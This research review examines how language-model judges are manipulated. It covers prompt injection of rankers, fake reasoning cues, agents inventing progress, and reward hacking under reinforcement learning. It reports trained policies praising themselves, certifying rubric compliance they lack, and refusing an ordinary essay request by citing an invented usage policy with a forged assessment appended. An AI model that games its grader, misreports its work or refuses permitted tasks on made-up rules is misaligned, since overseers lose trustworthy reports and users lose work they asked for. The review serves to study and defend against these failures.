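The new task was to output a single letter, which is all a pairwise judge has to produce. A system that ranks a list must return a whole order, and this mismatch probably explains the weaker results on lists. A new criterion works with any output format.

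The new-criterion attack requires a model that can apply a criterion. On Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the study, the new task succeeded in 99.8% of pairs and the new criterion in only 3.1%. A judge needs the same ability to follow its own rubric, so a judge that follows rubrics better can also be more vulnerable to false ones. The pattern has exceptions, such as Gemma-3-27B, which changed its choice in 71.0% of pairs, fewer than the smaller Gemma-3-12B.

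In a small test on real web pages, the larger model was also less susceptible to attack. Qian and colleagues took ten queries with ten Google results each and attacked the page that the model had ranked last. Depending on the ranking prompt, the page rose by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B but only 0.75 to 2.25 places with Llama-3-70B.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, pointed out this contradiction and ran a larger replication. They confirmed that larger models are generally more vulnerable, but also found that two Flan-T5 models were highly resistant. These models have an encoder-decoder design, which means they process the whole input in both directions before they write, whereas most current models read from left to right. Flan-T5 can still be manipulated by text that contains no instruction, though, as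 Raina and colleagues showed with their score-raising phrases.

A high success rate also does not show how much worse a search company's results will be. An attack can succeed by moving one irrelevant passage above another, which leaves the results no worse for the user. Qian and colleagues reported that ranking quality for Llama-3-70B fell from 74.3 to 7.4 on a scale of 100, but they had put the attack in every irrelevant passage among the top 100 results. Yin and colleagues also measured ranking quality in more specialised subjects, and found that a high success rate did not always come with a severe drop in quality.

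### Text that imitates reasoning

A candidate can also influence the judge without proposing any criteria, by including text that looks like reasoning. *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces THEATER, a benchmark for measuring this. The researchers tested 17 models from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI, including GPT-5. Each model chose the better of two answers, first without and then with one of six kinds of added text.

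| Type | Added text | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Wait cue | Words of hesitation | Between the answers |
| Metalinguistic cue | A remark that thinking is under way | Between the answers |
| Reflective cue | A phrase that signals second thoughts | Between the answers |
| Shallow reasoning | A brief endorsement of the wrong answer, for instance by unnamed experts | After both answers |
| Deep reasoning | A flawed argument in several steps for the wrong answer | After both answers |
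| Fake reflection | An argument that starts with the right answer and then changes its mind | After both answers |

Four of the eight datasets were subjective and contained pairs of responses labelled by preference. The other four contained factual questions on mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. The three short cues lowered accuracy by up to 15% on the most vulnerable datasets. Most of the averages behind that figure appear to be percentages of the starting accuracy. On Truthy-DPO, the preference dataset with the largest drop, the accuracy of ordinary models fell from 65% to between 54% and 57%, a loss of about 9 points. Accuracy on the factual datasets typically fell by 2% to 9%. Each dataset had only 100 items, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

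These cues can mislead a judge even though they contain no argument. Wang, Tang and colleagues suggest that words of hesitation often come before a corrected conclusion in training data, so models learn to trust whatever follows them. In the cue tests, the wrong answer always came second, right after the added phrase. If this explanation is right, the same phrase would have helped the judge whenever the right answer came second. The experiment therefore measures a push towards the later answer, which lowered accuracy only because that answer was always wrong.

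The longer additions are a fairer test because the order of the answers was random. Wang, Tang and colleagues found that the brief endorsement lowered accuracy the most. With it, ordinary models scored 49% on Truthy-DPO and reasoning models scored 44%, both slightly worse than guessing. Both groups scored 60% when the addition was an argument in several steps. A longer argument may give the judge something to refute, while a bare claim about expert opinion does not.

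The chemistry results complicate the study's conclusion that subjective tasks are the most vulnerable. Ordinary models answered 78% of the chemistry questions correctly without added text, but only 39% to 43% with the three longer additions. Reasoning models fell from 76% to between 55% and 59%. The comparison is rough because the baseline comes from the tests with a fixed answer order, but the ordinary models' drop of more than 30 points far exceeds the headline 15%. Judges seem to be less easily swayed by a stray phrase when the question is factual, but this helps much less against a technical argument they can't easily check.

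An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that the kind of endorsement also matters. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) falsely told five models that most people preferred the wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one preference dataset fell from 73% to 37%, and Llama 3.3's fell from 75% to 19%. On the four factual datasets, the average loss was at most 4 points. When the false support came from an authority instead, the pattern reversed. Average accuracy fell by 11 to 17 points on the factual datasets but hardly changed or even rose on the preference datasets. Both effects are understandable, because popularity is some evidence of which response people prefer but almost none about a chemical quantity, where an expert's word is better evidence. Still, the judges were wrong to accept either kind of claim without support.

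DeepSeek-R1's published reasoning shows how such a claim enters the justification. In one example from THEATER, a user asks a chatbot which restaurant near it is best. One response offers to search if the user gives a location, and the other explains that an AI has no location. Without added text, DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards the second response. When told that experts favoured the first, it noted the claim and wrote that it still needed to reason for itself. It then argued for the first response and added that experts probably preferred it because it was "solution-oriented". The expert preference was made up, and the added text gave no reason for it, so DeepSeek-R1 had made up the explanation.

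This is a single case, and the study's other claims about reasoning traces are less convincing. Wang, Tang and colleagues argue that hesitation words make reasoning models overconfident, but their evidence is a count of uncertain and confident phrases in a few traces. In their published examples about the deep web and about proteins, the judge reached the right answer despite the cue.

Wang, Tang and colleagues also tried two prompts to protect the judge, one that warned against superficial reasoning and one that asked the model to self-reflect. Against the short cues, reasoning models gained 4 to 10 points on chemistry. On Truthy-DPO, self-reflection lowered the reasoning models' average by 8 points in the worst case, which the researchers take as a sign that reflection can backfire on subjective tasks. But the whole drop came from o1-mini, whose accuracy fell from 99% to 20%. The average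 of the other nine reasoning models was unchanged.

### Ordinary explanations

The additions in THEATER were deliberately misleading, but many candidates come with an explanation that nobody designed to deceive. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested whether such explanations cause the same problem. They showed 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and kept the answer fixed while varying the explanation. Some explanations were the reasoning a model produced with its answer, some were plain justifications written afterwards, and others used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

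When wrong answers came without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of them on average. This rate was low because the questions were hard, and the judges themselves answered only about half correctly. Plain justifications lowered the rejection rate by 12.7 points, and the model's own reasoning lowered it by 13.8. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective, lowering it by 12.5 points, and the techniques with the most persuasive language worked no better than the rest.

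The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate leniency from the ability to tell right from wrong. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(W) − z(R)  and  c = ½[z(W) + z(R)]

A higher d′ means that the judge separates right from wrong answers better, and a lower c means that it accepts answers more readily. On average across all judges, plain explanations lowered W from 42.4% to 29.7% and R from 23.3% to 12.6%. With these averages, c falls from −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ rises only from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge, averaged the results, and found the same clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in d′.

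Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the judges made more mistakes on wrong answers but fewer on right ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem, which would matter a great deal if most of the answers were wrong.

Two of the newer judges rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate also rose, but it became more lenient on a separate dataset. GPT-5.4 followed the general pattern of becoming more lenient, and its rate fell from 35.4% to about 27%. Warning the judges, or having them solve the question first, gave only limited protection that varied by model.

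### Agents that report success

An agent's record includes its actions, screenshots and usually its written reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* tested how much that reasoning affects a judge, using 800 records of agents working on websites and nine judges that could read screenshots. A language model rewrote the agent's reasoning at each step, while the actions and screenshots stayed the same, so any systematic change in the verdicts came from the rewriting.

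In one task, an agent had to find a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, with check-in on 30 March, but it clicked 31 March instead. In its original reasoning, the agent wrote only that it needed to select 30 March, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, noticed the wrong date and failed it. The reasoning was then rewritten to state that the agent had selected 30 March and that the website had confirmed it. Although the record still included the click on 31 March, Gemini passed the agent and wrote that the agent had applied the required filters correctly.

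Two of the five ways of rewriting changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. The other three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming website faults that never occurred, or redefining the task so that partial work seemed sufficient. Confident wording typically raised the false positive rate by 5 to 10 points. Inventing progress was the most effective, raising the rate by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and the open model GLM-4.1V.

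The share of failed runs that GPT-4o passed rose by 27.3 points, from about 29% to about 56%, a relative increase of 93.8%. The "up to 90%" in the paper's abstract must therefore be a relative increase. GPT-4o also reversed its verdict on 41.8% of the failed runs it had judged correctly.

Difficulty reading screenshots explains only part of the effect. When written descriptions replaced the screenshots, invented claims of progress still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 17.5 points. The judge now had both the evidence and the false claim as text, and it still often accepted the claim.

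In a smaller experiment, the agents wrote their own commentary. Two agents based on GPT-5-mini did the same 50 tasks, one instructed to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. Their real success rates were almost identical. GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 points, and GLM-4.1V overestimated it by 19.6. Some of that excess would have existed anyway, since GPT-4o also passes failed runs with honest commentary. Still, the agent benefited without optimisation or knowledge of the judge, which matters if the judge's verdicts are later used as training rewards.

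*Gaming the Judge* tested several remedies. A prompt that warned the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the effect of invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from about 7.5 to 3 points for both o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For Pixtral-12B, a smaller open model, the effect fell only from 36 to 32 points. A rubric that had the judge first list the key points the task required helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning. Taking a majority vote among 32 verdicts rather than 4 made little difference to GPT-4o, whose relative increase fell from nearly 93% to about 84%.

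The judges that resisted manipulation best also missed the most real successes. Strong warnings, or removing the agent's reasoning, reduced the judgment flip rate by up to 30–40% in relative terms but lowered recall (the share of real successes that the judge passes) by 10 to 20 points. Honest reasoning helps a judge understand what an agent was trying to do with each click, and o4-mini's recall fell by about 13 points without it.

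Whether the warning is worth using depends on how often the agent fails. In a hypothetical case, a warning prevents 9 wrong passes per 100 failed runs but makes the judge reject 15 more of every 100 successful ones. If the agent fails 80 of its 100 tasks, the warning prevents about 7 wrong passes and rejects 3 more successful runs. If it fails only 40, the warning prevents about 4 wrong passes and rejects 9 more successful runs. The benefit assumes that the agent invents progress in every failed run, while the added rejections affect honest agents too.

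### What the judge doesn't check

False rules, fake reasoning and invented progress all give the judge a ready-made justification. In most of these experiments, the judge already had what it needed to reject that justification. For example, the record showed the click on the wrong date, the image contradicted the explanation, and the spam filter's own instructions had not changed.

Better checking seems to help judges resist manipulation. In *Gaming the Judge*, the judges with stronger visual reasoning, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, were among the least affected by rewritten reasoning. False majorities had little influence on factual questions, which a judge can try to answer for itself. The chemistry results in THEATER are also consistent with this, if the models found the false arguments too hard to check.

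As a control in the image experiment, Cai and colleagues gave some answers an explanation that belonged to a different question in the same subject. All 14 judges became much stricter, and the share of correct answers they rejected rose by 30.7 percentage points. Empty text in the form of an explanation made them only slightly more likely to reject answers. So the judges did read the explanations and noticed when one didn't support the answer, but they were much worse at noticing when it didn't match the picture. This could be why persuasive language added nothing, since an explanation that fitted the answer had already passed the test that most judges applied.

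Checking claims against evidence would not catch every attack, however. A judge that looks carefully at the screenshots can catch invented progress, but a candidate can introduce a false criterion without saying anything false about the evidence. It is true that the email has no link and that the answer about boiling water gives the right temperature. Agents that redefine their task can also pass this check, because the partial work they describe may be real. To catch these cases, the judge has to compare the standard it is using with the one in its rubric.

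## Do models learn to write the judge's justification without an attacker?

In most of the experiments so far, a person or an attack program produced the misleading text. Reinforcement learning can also produce it, even when nobody intends to deceive the judge, because a policy trained on a judge's scores becomes more likely to write whatever the judge rewards. Policies trained this way have learned to praise their own answers, claim that those answers meet the rubric, and cite rules that don't exist.

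### How training finds the judge's mistakes

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for an answer y to a prompt x as

J(x, y, R) = r_true(x, y) + B(y) + ε

where R is the rubric, r_true is the answer's real quality, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases and ε is random noise. Training pushes J up, which can happen through better answers or through more bias. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when the average of B rises while the average real quality stays level or falls.

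Most of the studies below train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get each answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

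In an invented example, the judge gives seven of eight answers a 4. The eighth is no better, but it ends with a claim that it is complete and correct, and the judge gives it a 6. The average is 4.25 and the standard deviation is 0.66, so the eighth answer's advantage is (6 − 4.25) / 0.66 = 2.65. Training then makes everything in that answer more likely, including the last sentence. If the judge had added only 0.2 points for the self-praise, the advantage would still be 2.65, because the standard deviation would shrink in proportion. When the answers are otherwise equally good, a tiny bias can therefore affect training as much as a large one.

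This can happen without the policy seeing the judge's prompt, as long as the policy sometimes writes the rewarded text by chance. To see how quickly a policy finds a bias, Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a larger Qwen model and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected explicit self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus on both datasets they tried, one on instruction following and one on health. On the instruction-following dataset, this took about 478 training steps, compared with 116 for a bonus on particular words. Self-praise may have taken longer because, early in training, the odds of an answer praising itself were about half as high when it did the task well as when it didn't.

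The policy trained with the bonus scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. The same training without the bonus gave 33.3, and the original model scored 31.7. On Arena-Hard, where another language model is the judge, the self-praising policy did about as well as the original. Because the researchers planted the bias, the experiment shows that a policy can find a reward for self-praise, but not how often ordinary judges reward it.

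### An invented usage policy

Liu and colleagues, who planted no bias, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the scores of a reference judge, the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only a score. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores, then underwent reinforcement learning that rewarded matching its scores. Each judge supplied the rewards for training policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200 steps. The training judge and gpt-oss-120b then both scored the policies on 1,000 new instructions.

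Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while gpt-oss-120b rated them worse and worse. Larger judges delayed this decline, but neither they nor a penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented it. Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters got rising scores from both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss-120b scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

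Despite this apparent success, Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had stopped doing what users asked. When one user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful, the policy refused on the grounds that the platform didn't allow it to write text. It then marked the end of its response and added what looked like someone else's assessment, which called the refusal correct and cited an invented usage policy banning exactly this kind of essay. The researchers found the same strategy consistently across the 100 examples they inspected.

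The reference judge gave the refusal 9 out of 9. In its published reasoning, the judge treats the invented ban as real and says the refusal gave a clear reason and offered alternatives, which repeats the candidate's self-assessment almost word for word. The judge's prompt told it to check whether the answer was crafted to win a high score and, if so, to treat it as very poor. The judge considered this rule but wrote "There's no adversarial content." Liu and colleagues tried further changes to the prompt, some aimed at this specific strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

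The strategy combines criteria injection with justification manipulation. The false rule changes what counts as a good answer, because refusing would be right if the platform really banned essays. The candidate also contains a finished assessment, which the judge adopts as its reasoning. The attack on spam filters paired false rules with a ready-made check by design, but here an 8-billion-parameter model arrived at a similar combination through trial and error.

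The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing prompts, between o3 at 92.4% and Gemini-2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts, and the two Qwen policies did not reach the same level, so transfer is not guaranteed. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to fool.

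Ordinary tests of the judges gave little warning of this. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | How gpt-oss-120b rated the resulting policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Badly |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Badly |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Well |
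| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Well |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Badly |

The rubrics in the second row came from gpt-oss-120b, which wrote a separate one for each instruction. They raised the untrained 14B model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 and helped the trained one slightly. The judge became better at scoring ordinary answers, but not the unusual answers that training produced.

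The last row helps explain why some policies also fooled the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. The judge in that row learned to reason without gpt-oss-120b's examples, and the policies trained with it fooled only that judge. Judges that learned by copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably copied its weaknesses too, so policies that learned to exploit them also learned to exploit gpt-oss-120b. "Well" in the table is therefore not evidence of good answers.

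### Made-up requirements in pairwise judging

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with judges that compare two answers. The reward for each of the policy's eight answers was the share of the other seven that it beat. Again, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge did badly when gpt-oss-120b evaluated it, and the one trained with the reasoning judge did well. The latter, also based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard-V2's creative writing and 86.2% on its hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. These figures include the benchmark's correction for style. Without it, the policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, higher than any other model listed.

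In a published example, the user asked for a Python script that takes screenshots from a video at ten-second intervals. The policy wrote a script, then restated the user's request with extra requirements that its answer already met, including two specific headings, a closing word and the exact code it had written. The judge, GPT-4.1, treated the added requirements as the user's and marked down o3-mini's competing answer for lacking the headings, although o3-mini had never received that instruction.

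Arena-Hard tells the judge to write its own answer before looking for mistakes in the two candidates, which should give it an independent standard. But GPT-4.1 had already read the candidates in its prompt, and its answer followed the made-up requirements, which made them look more authoritative.

### Answers with nothing in them

A policy can also earn rewards by writing almost nothing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given a reference answer to each question and only had to decide whether the policy's response matched it. It kept accepting responses even after they had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openers that announced a solution without giving one.

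Zhao and colleagues call such responses master keys. They tested ten of them, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. None of the ten responses contains an answer, so the false positive rate is the share of responses that the judge accepted.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
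| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 judgments | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 truncated answers (Master-RM-7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Al Masoud and colleagues attribute the errors to judges solving the question themselves instead of checking the response. The judge then credits the candidate with the judge's own work. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation for mathematics. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder problems. On a set of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must also be another cause.

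Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 examples from an existing set of 160,000 judgments and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the questions. They kept only the first sentence of each answer, which usually just introduces the solution, and labelled it as incorrect. They then added these examples to the original set and trained a judge they call Master Reward Model (Master-RM) on the result. None of the ten test keys appeared among the added examples, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases.

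The table shows that the original 160,000 judgments account for most of the improvement, cutting the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated answers removed most of the remaining errors without making the judge too strict. Its agreement with human judges, corrected for chance, was 0.90 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.91 without the truncated answers. These tests used a fixed list of keys, but a policy in training keeps searching for new ones.

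### Answers that certify themselves

In training with rubrics, the judge usually decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion. A policy can then gain points by claiming to meet a criterion. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *OPD Before RL*, which compared two ways of preparing a small model for this training. In one, the model imitated complete answers by a larger model that could see the rubric. In the other, it wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for the next token at each step. Both versions then trained on rewards from Qwen3-32B, which marked each criterion as met or not met without giving reasons.

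A keyword search looked for answers that mentioned the rubric or asserted their own quality. After 600 steps of training on science questions, it flagged 75.2% of answers from the model that had imitated complete answers and 1.7% from the other model. Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with instructions to quote evidence and ignore unsupported claims. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's only from 0.894 to 0.889.

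One question asked for a derivation of a formula in statistical physics. The first model's answer said that it had presented the derivation, that it was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric's criteria. It got full marks. The second model wrote out actual formulas and got 0.648.

The first model may have picked up the habit from the answers it imitated. The larger model had written those answers under an instruction to maximise the rubric score, and Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that they contained some claims of compliance alongside real content. Reinforcement learning could then have amplified the claims. But when the researchers removed that instruction and repeated the training, the model instead learned to write outlines that told the reader what to explain. One outline, on why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, called for a quantitative example without giving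 one, and received 30 points out of 30. At step 896, stricter grading lowered this model's average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, saw similar behaviour in a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it with GRPO on the verdicts of Rubric-ARM-8B, which compares pairs of answers against a rubric, and tested it on the 541 prompts of IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. The policy ended 133 of its answers with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these explicitly claimed compliance. The original model ended 10 answers this way, and one of them explicitly claimed compliance. After training, the share of prompts on which the policy followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but most of the gain disappeared after a correction for style.

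Rubric-ARM did not cause this harm when Liu and Wang used it to pick the best and worst of eight answers to each prompt and trained a policy to prefer the better one. This policy followed every instruction on 73.9% of the prompts, slightly more than the original model. The different outcomes of the two kinds of training fit the account of training as a search. A judge choosing from a fixed set of answers can reward only the tricks already in them, whereas GRPO keeps generating new answers from a policy that has already adapted to the judge.

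A policy can also gain false credit in ways that are harder to spot than self-praise. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a policy's newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The judge often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, or gave credit for things the answers never stated. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

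gpt-oss-120b did very well here even though it had accepted the invented usage policy. This may be because Mahmoud and colleagues asked it about specific medical and scientific content, which a refusal doesn't contain, while Liu and colleagues asked it for a single overall score.

The contrast also matters for detecting reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends scoring the policy throughout training with a second, stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge would not widen the gap between their scores, so a widening gap indicates that the policy is exploiting the training judge. This method would catch the false credit from GPT-4o-mini. With gpt-oss-120b as the second judge, it would have missed the invented usage policy, because that model's scores rose along with the training judge's.

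### Learning what the grader wants

A policy can learn to praise its own answers out of habit, with no notion that a judge exists. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a more deliberate tendency called reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is any automated process that scores the model, such as a language-model judge or a set of software tests.

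They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of artificial documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set swapped those preferences. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

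| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was therefore very honest when it believed honesty would score well, so testing it only under that belief would have been reassuring.

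Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding, where the documents described preferences about trivial matters such as the type of quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the run, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply more suggestible. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had an even clearer effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

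A model like this might not need hundreds of training steps to discover self-praise by chance. If it believed that a judge rewarded claims of compliance, it could start making them immediately. This is an inference, because the experiments measured broken promises and coding style and did not test whether the model would write a false assessment of its own work.

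## Do judges follow the criteria they are given?

A judge can depart from its rubric even when the candidate is honest and nobody has trained a policy against the judge. Some studies test for this by comparing a judge's overall verdict with the scores it gave on each criterion. Others change something that shouldn't matter, such as the numbering of the scale, and check whether the verdict changes.

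### How much a detailed rubric adds

Early evidence suggested that detailed rubrics make little difference. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested judges with increasingly detailed instructions on eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria. The simplest prompt asked the judge to rate a text's general quality from 1 to 5. Another named one criterion, such as coherence, and the full rubric also defined the criterion and described what each score meant. The figures below are correlations with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

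| Judge | General quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo, but defining it added almost nothing. For criteria about writing quality, the judges' scores matched human ratings less well (0.44) than perplexity did (0.51). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and calculating it requires no instructions. A judge's scores may therefore depend heavily on what it had already learned about good writing.

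These results don't show that the judges ignored the rubric. If GPT-4 Turbo already understood coherence the same way as the human raters, defining it would have made little difference. Score descriptions are also there in large part to set how strict a judge should be, and correlation doesn't measure strictness. A judge that marks every text one point too low can correlate with people as well as a judge that scores at the right level.

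*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that judges given the same rubric differ widely in strictness. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its five official competencies. Their correlations with the human totals were all between 0.47 and 0.56. But on the exam's 1,000-point scale, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 below. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. The human scores came from online correction services and are a rough standard, but the gap between the judges doesn't depend on them.

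A more specific rubric can nearly remove differences between judges' scores. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which a frontier model turns an exam into a marking scheme that lists what a good answer contains and how many points each part is worth. With this scheme, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 16.7% for Sunkavalli's ENEM essays. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less.

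The two percentages come from different study designs, so they are only roughly comparable. Nearly all the benefit of the marking scheme came from the official answer, which a judge can compare with the student's. For an essay competency, the judge has to decide what standard is good enough, which may explain the contrast.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed instructions also substantially reduced how much a judge's scores varied between versions of a prompt. However, a judge that scores consistently can still be too strict.

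### Comparing the verdict with the judge's own scores

Feuer and colleagues tested adherence without human ratings, using only the criterion scores and overall verdicts from their Arena-Hard judges. Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in the overall verdicts that the criterion scores explain. The calculation starts with a linear regression:

o_i = β₀ + β₁f_i1 + … + β_k f_ik + ε_i

Here o_i is the overall verdict in judgment i, and f_i1 to f_ik are the scores on the k criteria. The β values are the weights that fit the data best, and ε_i is the part of the verdict they leave unexplained. A second regression adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores, in case the judge combines the criteria in a more complicated way. For each regression,

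R² = 1 − Σ(o_i − ô_i)² / Σ(o_i − ō)²

where ô_i is the fitted verdict and ō is the average verdict. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

In an invented example with one criterion, a judge gives five answers criterion scores of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 and overall scores of 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5. The best-fitting line predicts that the overall score equals the criterion score. The average overall score is 3, so the total sum of squares is 4 + 4 = 8. The predictions are off by 1 for every answer except the third, where the prediction is exact, so the residual sum of squares is 4. R² is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, so half the variation in overall scores is unexplained. Adding a squared term doesn't improve the fit.

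On Arena-Hard Auto, Feuer and colleagues obtained these results:

| Judge | Linear R² | R² with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
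| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

Without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores on the criteria were almost useless for predicting its overall verdicts. Reasoning made the scores better predictors for both models that could use it, though they still left most of the variation in DeepSeek's verdicts unexplained.

### What "unexplained" can mean

Feuer and colleagues interpret a low R² as a sign that verdicts deviate from the rubric. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) calls the unexplained variance "implicit bias", which no weighting of the criteria could capture. It takes the square root of the unexplained share but still describes the result as a fraction of the variance, so GPT-4o-mini's unexplained share is given as 0.51 instead of 0.26.

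The claim about weighting holds only for a fixed set of weights, but Feuer and colleagues' prompt let the judge weight the criteria differently for each query. To see why this matters, suppose that a judge bases its verdicts on programs entirely on correctness and its verdicts on poems entirely on style:

| Task | Correctness | Style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Program | 1 | 5 | 1 |
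| Poem | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Poem | 1 | 5 | 5 |

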